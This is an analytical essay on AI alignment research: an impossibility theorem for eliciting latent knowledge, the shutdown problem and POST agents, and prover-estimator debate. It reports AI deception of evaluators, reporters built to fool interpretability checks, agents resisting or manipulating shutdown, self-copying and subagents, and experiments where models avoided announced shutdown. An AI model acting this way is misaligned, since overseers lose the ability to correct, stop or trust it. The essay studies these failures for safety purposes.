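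## What the 2026 impossibility theorem for ELK proves

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens published *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They start from the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator, define the terms exactly, and prove which agents training might produce. According to the abstract, no strategy that relies on feedback about an agent's behaviour guarantees an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. The theorem also has a condition that the abstract omits, and that condition determines how much of the ELK record the theorem explains.

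### An agent in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with an agent in it. Some variables represent facts about the world. One represents the agent's decision, and the arrows into it show what the agent observes before deciding. Another represents the utility, which is the score the agent gets.

Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI that reads a piece of code and says whether it is correct. A human engineer judges the same code, and the AI scores 1 if its answer matches the engineer's verdict and 0 if it doesn't.

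A variable is latent if the developers can't observe it. If the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the code's correctness is latent, so the score can depend only on the verdict and not directly on whether the code is correct.

The diagram also allows for changed circumstances, which the paper calls distributions. For instance, an attacker might write the code instead of an ordinary programmer. Developers can train the agent in some distributions but not in all of them. The other definitions are:

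- A *policy* is a rule that gives an answer for anything the agent might observe. An agent is a map that gives a policy for each distribution.
- A *training strategy* consists of an objective, which scores answers using only what the developers can observe, and an algorithm, which gathers data and turns an initial agent into a trained one.
- An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if no policy would get a higher average score than its own in any of them.
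- An answer is *honest* if it is the one the agent itself considers most probable.
- An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable. This is ELK's human simulator, except that the evaluator could also be a program or a team with AI assistants.

A solution to ELK is then a training strategy that produces a robustly capable agent whose answers are honest, even about latent variables.

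This definition of honesty avoids the question of what an AI "really knows", but it changes the problem slightly. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is in the vault, a 35% chance that a robber has it and a 25% chance that it is somewhere else. Under this definition, the honest answer is "in the vault", though the agent thinks this is probably false. The ELK report required only that a reporter not give an answer it unambiguously knows is worse than another, so it would be hard to fault a reporter for answering either "in the vault" or "a robber has it".

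Honest answers can also be false, because the person answering lacks information or has a bad model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest mistake for lack of information. Another referee might reject accurate reports because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes.

Theorem 4.1 covers agents with neither problem. In suitable environments, if what the agent observes determines the answer, then every agent above some level of capability guesses correctly, so its honest answers are the true ones. Developers can therefore reward honesty by rewarding true answers, wherever they can recognise them. The proof uses an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment if it does well enough under enough changes to that environment.

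### Two goals with the same score

Suppose the engineer judges every piece of code in training correctly, but an attacker can write code that fools her.

| Code | Is it correct? | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: works as intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: crashes immediately | No | No | No | No |
| Training: has a bug the engineer spots | No | No | No | No |
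| Adversarial: fails on one rare input | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both agents get full marks in training.

Lemma 1 generalises this to any two goals. It calls a training environment ambiguous between them if the same policies are optimal for both in every training distribution. The second goal diverges substantially from the first if, in some distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second is very bad for the first. The lemma then says:

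*Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially divergent goal, the strategy may output an agent that pursues the divergent goal outside training.*

The proof takes four steps:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for the divergent goal in every distribution.
2. The two goals have the same optimal policies in training, so this agent is also robustly capable for the training goal.
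3. By assumption, the strategy may output any such agent, so it may output this one.
4. In some distribution outside training, this agent does very badly by the training goal.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to questions:

*Suppose the training objective rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but does make some in a distribution outside it. If the strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.*

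The proof considers two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same policies are optimal for both goals there. The goals require different answers when the evaluator is wrong, and the theorem then follows from the lemma.

The argument needs one more step, because the lemma requires the simulator to do very badly on some distribution, while the theorem assumes only that the evaluator makes mistakes. If only one piece of code in a million fools the engineer, the simulator is almost always right. In the code example, we can fix this by choosing a distribution in which the attacker submits only code that fools her, so that the simulator is wrong every time.

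### When the evaluator makes mistakes in training

Theorem 5.1 is about less careful developers, and its conclusion sounds much stronger:

*If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it is the evaluation simulator.*

A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. If the engineer presses the wrong button at random 10% of the time, the most probable verdict is still the true one, so honesty still gets the best score. But suppose she misses a certain kind of timing bug 80% of the time. When the code has that bug, calling it correct earns 0.8 points on average and telling the truth earns 0.2. An agent with the best possible score therefore calls the code correct while believing that it isn't.

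Christiano and colleagues had treated any labelling mistake as favouring the human simulator. The theorem narrows this to mistakes the agent can predict, so for anyone deciding how to check labels, random slips matter less than a blind spot that all the labellers share.

The theorem covers less than its "every" suggests, because "robustly capable" means exactly optimal. If the timing bug appears in one piece of code in 1,000, an honest agent averages 999.2 points per 1,000 and the simulator averages 999.8. The honest agent therefore isn't robustly capable by this definition, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Real training seldom reaches an exact optimum.

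An optimal score in training also determines only the answers in training. An agent could copy the engineer's blind spot there, answer honestly everywhere else, and still be robustly capable. The proof establishes only that the agent gives dishonest answers in the training distributions, although Friedl and colleagues describe bad generalisation as guaranteed in this case. The proof relies on the result about accurate world models to show that those answers differ from the agent's beliefs. That result applies only to an agent that does well under a wide range of changes to its environment, and the training distributions may not include enough of these changes.

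### What indifference means

The theorem applies only if the evaluator errs somewhere outside training. This condition excludes very little, because developers wouldn't need ELK if the evaluator never erred.

A more substantial condition is that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of those variables. This excludes the mismatch of concepts that the ELK report concentrated on. The theorem is stronger in one way as a result, because the two agents tie even when translation is trivial. But it can't explain a counterexample in which honest translation is too complicated. If a predictor has nothing corresponding to "diamond", even the definition of an honest answer no longer applies.

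Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also require that the agent's answer affect nothing except its score. This may hold in training, but in the SmartVault people would cancel a plan if the reporter warned them about it. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need this condition.

The abstract omits the theorem's indifference condition. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either. They include this condition when they summarise the theorem in their conclusion, but the abstract refers instead to strategies that depend only on the agent's behaviour, which is a different condition.

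To see the difference, imagine an algorithm that tries all possible reporters from shortest to longest and stops at the first one that agrees with every label. It tests each reporter only on its answers, but it isn't indifferent. If developers knew that the shortest reporter to pass was the direct translator, they could be certain of getting an honest reporter. Whether this algorithm "depends only on behaviour" is debatable, but Theorem 5.2 clearly doesn't cover it.

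The phrase "for all the developers know" also matters because the training algorithm is formally a map, so the same data and initial agent always give the same result. "May" therefore has to refer to what the developers don't know, or to chance in how they gather the data. Suppose gradient descent always produced the honest agent, for reasons nobody had discovered. The strategy would still count as indifferent, and the theorem would still imply that it may produce the simulator. That would be correct in the sense that the developers couldn't rule out the simulator, even though it never appeared.

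If we grant indifference, the rest of the argument is short. Training might produce any agent with an optimal training score, and the simulator has one, so training might produce the simulator. The substantive step is showing that the simulator's score is optimal, which I think is a modest result. It makes the tie in the ELK report exact and extends it to any fallible evaluator.

The theorem therefore rules out certainty that a strategy will produce an honest agent, but it is compatible with a strategy that does so in 999 runs out of 1,000. Under ARC's worst-case standard, though, the possibility of a dishonest agent is enough to reject a method.

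Even a low success rate could be useful in practice. In its prize results, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that getting one direct translator into a collection of reporters would provide most of the value. If each run independently had a 10% chance of producing one, 44 runs would include at least one with 99% probability. Developers would still have to work out which reporter to trust. In ARC's own counterexamples, the collection might not contain a direct translator, though the theorem gives no reason to expect it to lack one.

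### Whether the theorem explains the failed proposals

Many ELK contest entries were attempts to make training favor one reporter over another that gives the same answers on the labelled cases. We can check each entry against the theorem by asking what selects the reporter.

| Proposal | What selects the reporter | Does Theorem 5.2 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI assistants to improve the labels | Agreement with a better evaluator | Yes, if that evaluator can still be wrong |
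| Extrapolate from a series of better and better evaluators | Agreement with each of them | Yes, if all of them can be wrong |
| Train in simulations | Agreement with labels that are true by construction | Yes, if the labelling can go wrong in the real world |
| Penalise complexity or computation time | The cost of running or describing the reporter, as well as its answers | No |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | How useful the answers are, including unlabelled ones | No |
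| Penalise abrupt changes in answers | Comparisons between unlabelled cases | No |
| Compress the predictor's state | What the compressor leaves out | No |
| Train a sequence of reporters | The size of the change from the last reporter | No |

The second proposal is to train the reporter on the judgements of people who have had more and more time to investigate, and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. ARC objected that the reporter might instead learn to simulate an evaluator slightly better than any in training, whom a clever plan could still fool. Such a reporter would be the evaluation simulator described in the theorem, except that it would simulate a better evaluator.

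The theorem covers none of the six categories of proposals that ARC lists as prizewinning. The proposals it does cover appear in ARC's write-up under "other proposals". This follows from the contest rules, which required a winning entry to get past the human simulator. The theorem explains why the first strategy in the ELK report failed, and why attempts to fix it with better labels also failed. The contest was mostly about strategies beyond these.

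A prizewinning proposal that uses causal interventions is an example of what is left unexplained. Developers ask the reporter a hypothetical question, such as what would follow if the diamond were gone. They look for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer "gone", rerun the later stages of the prediction, and have a person check whether the reporter's other answers fit. A human simulator should have trouble passing this check, because its answers don't come from the part of the state that represents the diamond.

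The breaker's reporter monitors one fixed part of the predictor's state. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If the developers alter it, the reporter decodes the alteration into a hypothetical scenario and simulates a human answering questions about that scenario. Altering this part is a smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model of the world, so the developers' search selects it. The reporter's answers then pass every check.

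Theorem 5.2 doesn't imply that such a reporter exists. The proposal can't even be stated in the theorem's terms, because Friedl and colleagues define an agent by the answers it gives in each distribution. Two networks that always give the same answers therefore count as the same agent, even if they work differently inside.

Before the theorem can be applied to a strategy with a complexity penalty, someone has to show that the simulator, or some modified version of it, could win despite the penalty. That is already a counterexample to the strategy, so the theorem adds nothing. Someone could reply that developers don't know whether a translator is simpler than a simulator. For all they know, the penalty may select either, which makes the strategy indifferent between the two and brings it under the theorem. The proof would work if the simulator were one of the possible outputs, but not knowing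 which is simpler doesn't show that it is. The same problem arises if we build the penalty into the training goal and apply Lemma 1, because we would have to show that a bad reporter is optimal for the new goal too.

The case against each prizewinning proposal therefore still depends on the assumptions behind its own counterexample, and the theorem doesn't make any of those assumptions more likely to be true.

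The theorem affects how we should count failed proposals. Under the worst-case standard, a proposal that relies only on labels from a fallible evaluator would fail even if ELK were solvable by other means, so its failure is no evidence that ELK is unsolvable. Estimates of how much evidence the contest provides should therefore exclude such entries from the effective number of attempts.

### Training that has preferences

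Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the theorem as of early December 2026. Two other papers from that summer bear on how often training would produce the simulator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that gradient descent favors some solutions over others in practice. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, and strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of the errors in those labels. The paper proposes using these tendencies by telling the model in each training example how reliable the evaluator is, then telling it in use that the evaluator is better than any in training. This is similar to the contest entries that extrapolated from a series of evaluators.

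In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting it, where *s* measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When the researchers then told the model that *s* was zero, it accepted 22% of wrong answers on average, compared with 48% for models trained without descriptions of the evaluator.

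The average covers nine training runs that differed only in their random seed. Six learned to follow the description of the evaluator, and the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The three failures aren't examples of Theorem 5.2, because those runs apparently never learned to respond to the evaluator. The test was also easier than ELK, because telling the truth already earned more than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1.

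A second experiment is more relevant to Theorem 5.1. Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted text, naming the slant each time, and then asked for unbiased text. Its responses to opposing prompts were even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on the same text without the slant named. So a model can learn to reproduce an evaluator's bias in training and still do better outside it. The proof of Theorem 5.1 does not rule this out. But the original model scored 82% before this training, so it already had some idea of what "unbiased" meant. An AI that knows about a kind of tampering no human has thought of may not have similar help from its earlier training.

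Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, replace "may" with a probability. Ward, who worked on the impossibility theorem, is also one of the authors. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind a safety check would make some serious harm too likely, and they prove that, under their assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

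Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. As an illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, and *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

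This kind of argument could make the theorem's "may" unimportant, but I doubt it works for the human simulator. The simulator's errors are coordinated without anything steering towards harm, because they all follow from the single rule of answering as a human would. Training could also favour that rule just because it is simple and fits the labels, so *C* might be large even though nobody rewards consequences.

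Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Their training data distinguish "someone claimed that the diamond is safe" from "the diamond is safe", so that developers can ask about the diamond itself rather than what people say about it. This works only if the second kind of statement keeps its meaning when nobody can check it. They treat this as an assumption to test and acknowledge that ELK is "not fully resolved".

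## Changing the problem after a counterexample or a proof

An impossibility proof covers only the methods that meet its premises, so a builder can also read it as a list of things to change. The ELK theorem, for instance, doesn't cover a training strategy that isn't indifferent between the honest agent and the simulator. A cause shared by many counterexamples can be used in the same way. The procedure has five steps:

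1. List the premises that make the problem fail.
2. Choose one to drop or weaken.
3. State the new formulation.
4. Check that a solution to it would still be useful.
5. Give it back to the breaker.

The fourth step is needed because any problem becomes solvable if we weaken it enough. For example, if an ELK reporter is allowed to refuse questions, it can avoid lying by refusing all of them, but then developers learn nothing about the diamond. The fifth step is needed because dropping a premise removes only one argument for failure, and the breaker may find another.

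### Two ways to save a claim

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians revise a claim after a counterexample. His main example in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Campbell's *Grappling with Monsters* describes cases where the result is not 2. A picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a small cube sitting on a larger one gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

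One response is to declare that a picture frame isn't a polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (Baskent, 2012) explains that it excludes objects nobody had in mind when they proposed the conjecture. The formula survives, but we learn nothing about which other shapes will break it, and the next exception will need another definition.

The other response is to go back to the proof. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) describes how mathematicians look for the "guilty lemma", the step that the counterexample also breaks, and make it explicit. The standard proof of Euler's formula removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible with a picture frame. The proof then divides the faces into triangles, assuming that each new line cuts a face in two. The stacked cubes have a ring-shaped face, and a line from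 its inner edge to its outer edge leaves it in one piece. The repaired theorem therefore covers only shapes that can be flattened in this way and have no ring-shaped faces. Anyone can check a new shape for both properties without counting its corners.

Lakatos called this lemma-incorporation, and it gives a test for revisions in alignment. A good revision states a condition that comes from the failed step and that people can check without first knowing whether the method works. An ELK builder who assumes that translation takes less computation than simulation passes this test. A builder who answers each counterexample by saying that the predictor "didn't really know" fails it, unless they can define knowing independently.

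### Early attempts at the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design a capable agent that does useful work, shuts down when someone presses a button, and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) added the requirement that any new agents the agent builds must also obey the button. This is hard because an agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running.

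One simple proposal is to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues objected that penalties don't remove the agent's reason to deceive, so it would search for ways of misleading its programmers that fall outside their definition of deception.

They also considered an agent that is unsure of its goal and learns about it from people. If it were instructed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It is unsure what satisfies people, but it doesn't doubt the instruction itself.

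A more formal proposal gives the agent one score for normal work and another for shutting down after a press. As an illustration, suppose that normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance of a press. By manipulating its programmers, the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9 points. Its average scores are then:

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
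|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets 0 points for shutting down, it stops people from pressing the shutdown button. If it gets 20, it tries to get the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. If it gets 10, it leaves the button alone, but the right number changes whenever the agent's prospects change. The easier manipulation is, the more exact the number has to be.

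Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that keeps the two scores equal on average as prospects change. The agent then shuts down when the shutdown button is pressed, and it won't give up any of its normal score to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues found that this still fails in two ways.

Suppose an agent running a building site has to write software for the heavy machinery. It won't accept any inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the shutdown button, because the correction compensates it for anything it would lose in a botched shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) addresses this by defining the problem in a way that separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and its subagents have actually shut down.

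In the other case, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it gets 5 points on average. But it could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average score when the button isn't pressed is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

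None of these proposals met all the requirements. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to give up utility maximisation, although they didn't know what could replace it.

### Thornley's list of premises

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, made the difficulty precise with three theorems, each for agents that satisfy certain conditions:

- An agent that prefers what happens without a press will try to prevent one. An agent that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause one.
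- An agent with many preferences will seldom lack a preference about shutdown. Suppose an agent collects facts and can have a short or a long life, with 0 to 5 facts in either. That makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, because adding a single fact to either side breaks a tie.
- A patient agent will pay to influence the button. If it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will also give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown that would cost it those 101.

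To be sure that an agent won't manipulate the button, developers have to be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley therefore asked, for each condition, whether an agent could violate it and still be useful, and whether violating it would help.

| Condition | Theorems | What happens if we drop it |
|---|---|---|
| A preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | All three | Armstrong's correction does this, with the failures above |
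| Preferences are transitive | All three | No clear benefit |
| The agent thinks at least one step ahead | First | The agent is probably useless |
| The agent prefers better odds of getting what it prefers | First | The agent can't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Shifting probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to the agent | First | No clear benefit |
| The agent doesn't mind manipulating the button as such | First | Promising, but hard to verify |
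| The agent can compare any two options (completeness) | Second and third | Unclear in 2024, and later Thornley's choice |
| The agent is patient | Third | The agent is safer but less useful |

The third theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about its score at each step and when shutdown comes.

Thornley objects to the obvious candidate, training the agent to dislike manipulating the button, because developers couldn't tell how general or how strong the dislike was. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to block it.

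Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this objection sets too high a standard. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that continuing would be dangerous. An agent that falls well short of doing everything we want may still care enough about people to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

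The experiments that Thorstad discusses had mixed results. The three most capable of thirteen models avoided an announced shutdown 88–95% of the time while working on maths problems. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, two of the three almost always complied, but Grok 4 still avoided it 72% of the time. Another team later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. None of these tasks could have led to a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence about the cases Thorstad has in mind. But if compliance depends on how the request is worded, developers have reason to doubt that they have instilled a general aversion.

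*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead changes the requirements by proposing an agent that wants to be shut down and does useful work as a means to that end. If it escapes human control, it switches itself off. Soares and colleagues had already objected that such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson consider this a less serious problem.

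### Dropping complete preferences

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the completeness premise. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take mint with chips over plain mint. We can't represent these choices by giving each flavour a score.

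Thornley's agent has preferences between lives of the same length and none between lives of different lengths. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. "No preference" here describes only the agent's behaviour, which is to choose at random. An agent that wants paperclips prefers more of them when it compares lives of the same length, but no number of paperclips makes it prefer a longer life to a shorter one.

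We wouldn't want an agent to choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent wouldn't face the choice in that form, because it can never be certain when shutdown will come. Whatever it does, shutdown could come after any length of time, and its actions only change how likely each length is. He adds the condition, which he expects competent agents to meet anyway, that an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Similarly, a customer who doesn't mind which flavour a wheel lands on won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel.

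In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it:

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent considers each trajectory length separately and allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip at both lengths. It does this even though its goal is bad, so developers don't need to get the goal right first.

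The result depends on there being, for every way of resisting shutdown, a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every length of life and better for at least one. So a breaker should look for resistance that has no disadvantage or brings some other benefit. For instance, an agent that copied itself to a larger server might become harder to switch off and also make more paperclips in a life of any length, and Thornley's condition wouldn't prevent that.

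Subagents are a problem here too, as they were on the building site. According to a reply to a question about Cullen and colleagues' *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (2026), which Thornley co-wrote, POST guarantees nothing if creating subagents looks worthwhile at every trajectory length. The reply's defence is that the easiest subagents to make are exact copies, which would share the original's lack of preference, and that the agent wouldn't use resources to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

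Critics have raised a different problem, that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Philosophers disagree about whether doing so is rational, but developers only need it to be possible.

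### Testing the revised agents

Thornley and colleagues train for POST by reducing an agent's reward each time it chooses a length it has already chosen, so it earns the most reward by varying the length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reports success with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen and colleagues later trained four language models. In October 2026, they replaced their earlier results after finding that the order of the options had partly caused those results.

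In the new tests, a model can pay to make a later shutdown more likely. In one example, this lowers the score from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late, but raises the average from 5.1 to 5.5. An agent that behaved as Thornley predicts would always decline. The table gives the share of answers that paid:

| Model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After POST training |
|---|---|---|
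| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% |

The training helped, but every model still paid most of the time. When paying raised the average only slightly, the trained models paid in 45–73% of answers. They had learned to choose between fixed lengths largely at random, so they don't clearly have a preference between them by Thornley's behavioural definition. If they have none, another condition in the argument, such as the unwillingness to bribe the ice cream shop, doesn't hold for them. More capable models may come closer to meeting that condition, but the tests give developers no reason to assume that it holds.

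Thorstad's main objection to POST is about usefulness. Cullen and colleagues compare an agent's score with the best possible score for the length of life it chose. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 100 in a long one. If it chooses between them at random and collects every coin available, it counts as perfectly useful, but it averages only 50.5 coins. An agent that always chooses the long life gets 100.

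This comes close to monster-barring, because the measure excludes the missing coins by definition. Cullen and colleagues openly say that the average score would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness, and they plan to test that next. Thornley can also reply that agents in the real world choose between probabilities, so they wouldn't pick lengths at random. But these agents would still refuse to spend any effort on gaining more time, even if the extra time were worth far more to their users than the effort.

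Dropping completeness passes Lakatos's test. Soares and colleagues had assumed completeness by giving the agent a utility function, and Thornley identified that assumption as the step that made indifference so fragile. He also stated the other conditions his solution needs, including one about what the agent loses by resisting shutdown, so someone looking for counterexamples can tell exactly which cases might still go wrong.

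*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favours incomplete preferences, but uses a different model, in which a shutdown order is one of the instructions an AI assistant may receive.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

AI debate is a proposal for judging answers that are too complicated for people to check directly. Two AIs argue before a weaker judge. The first breaks its claim into smaller claims, the second picks one it thinks is false, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check. A short debate might then be enough to judge a long argument, provided the honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument.

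*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on a project that included many debates between people. It describes a counterexample called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion and neither debater knows which step is wrong.

Testing for primes is an example. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two different 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges, and claims that each range contains no factors. The honest debater knows that exactly one of the claims about the ranges is false, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of picking the range that contains the factor.

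The honest debater could object that there must be a mistake somewhere. But if judges accept this objection without being shown a specific mistake, dishonest debaters can use it against sound arguments. In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too, but harder questions may have no such shortcut.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

The counterexample depends on the rule that the honest debater must point to a false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) drops that rule. One AI, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller ones as before. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate then moves to that claim.

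Suppose a dishonest prover makes 1,000 claims, one of them false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 99.9%. If we treat the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The prover could do better only by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't do without knowing where the false claim is.

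The difficulty now falls on the honest prover. Suppose all 1,000 claims are true but the estimator still assigns each a probability of 99.9%. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains little by challenging any one of them, but together the errors are enough to defeat a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, which means roughly that the honest prover has an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. An argument that needs all 1,000 claims to be true isn't stable, but one that needs only a majority of 1,000 independent observations to be right is stable, because at 99.9% each a correct majority is virtually certain.

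Under this assumption, an honest debater can provably win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof shows that a winning strategy exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

The protocol answers the counterexample for false conclusions because it doesn't require anyone to find the mistakes that dishonest provers hide. For true conclusions, it adds the condition that the argument be stable. This is lemma-incorporation because the condition comes from the step that failed: hidden errors are dangerous when a single one can overturn the conclusion, and it is at least possible to check an argument for stability before anyone debates it. Monster-barring would have been a rule that an argument doesn't count as an argument unless the debaters can locate its mistakes.

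Whether the new formulation is useful depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. The argument that checks ranges of factors isn't stable, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it even when the number is prime. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a long proof that needs every step, unless the prover can find a version with more redundancy. An honest prover with only a fragile argument may lose, so the judge shouldn't conclude that a claim is false just because a prover failed to establish it.

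## Deciding when to stop

A revised formulation goes back to the breaker, who may defeat that one too. The people working on it can then continue, pause or abandon it. If they pause, they move to other work but keep the log and write down what would lead them to restart the project. If they abandon the formulation, they can still pursue the goal behind it, since another formulation may be worth trying.

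The log of failures gives some guidance:

| What the log shows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| New counterexamples need stronger assumptions than the old ones | Continue, because the builder is closing off the easier ways to fail |
| Failures still reveal causes that nobody knew about | Continue, even if no proposal is close to working |
| New failures repeat known causes, and nobody has a different idea | Pause |
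| The next step needs a definition, tool or experiment that doesn't exist yet | Pause, and restart when it does |
| A general counterexample covers every method the formulation allows | Abandon the formulation |

Only a general counterexample comes close to settling the matter, and nobody has one for ELK. The other signs can mislead. A breaker may rely on a strong assumption just because it came to mind first, so it helps to ask for the weakest assumption that still breaks the proposal. Small technical objections are also ambiguous. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski points out that a breaker may suspect that a whole plan is doomed and still find only small flaws in it. If the suspicion is right, the breaker can at least rule out one version after another, though slowly.

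### Lakatos's test and Feyerabend's complaint

Imre Lakatos, who distinguished good repairs to Euler's formula from bad ones, later applied a similar idea to whole fields of science. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong.

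Imre Lakatos imagined an astronomer who finds a planet straying from its calculated path. The astronomer keeps Newton's laws and blames the pull of an unseen second planet. When a better telescope shows nothing, he blames a dust cloud for hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he blames a magnetic field for disturbing the satellite's instruments.

Proposing an unseen planet to explain an anomaly can be good science. Astronomers did this when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 they found Neptune within about one degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its adjustments only explain away what has already gone wrong.

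By this test, a repair to an ELK proposal is progressive if it also defeats counterexamples that the builder didn't have in mind, and degenerating if it blocks only the latest one. The test also applies to the breaker. A breaker who believes that ELK is unsolvable, but needs a more far-fetched assumption after every repair, is also adjusting a protective belt around that belief.

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that the standard can't be used to decide anything without a time limit. A programme that looks degenerating may be about to recover, and if waiting is allowed, so is waiting a little longer. Lakatos himself had discussed such a case, William Prout's 1815 suggestion that every atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to be a counterexample for a century, until chemists learned that it is a mixture of atoms with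 weights close to 35 and 37.

Lakatos replied that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, as long as its supporters admit how badly it is doing. Journals may still reject their papers, and funders may refuse them money. Feyerabend thought this conceded the argument, because no scientist's choice would then count as irrational.

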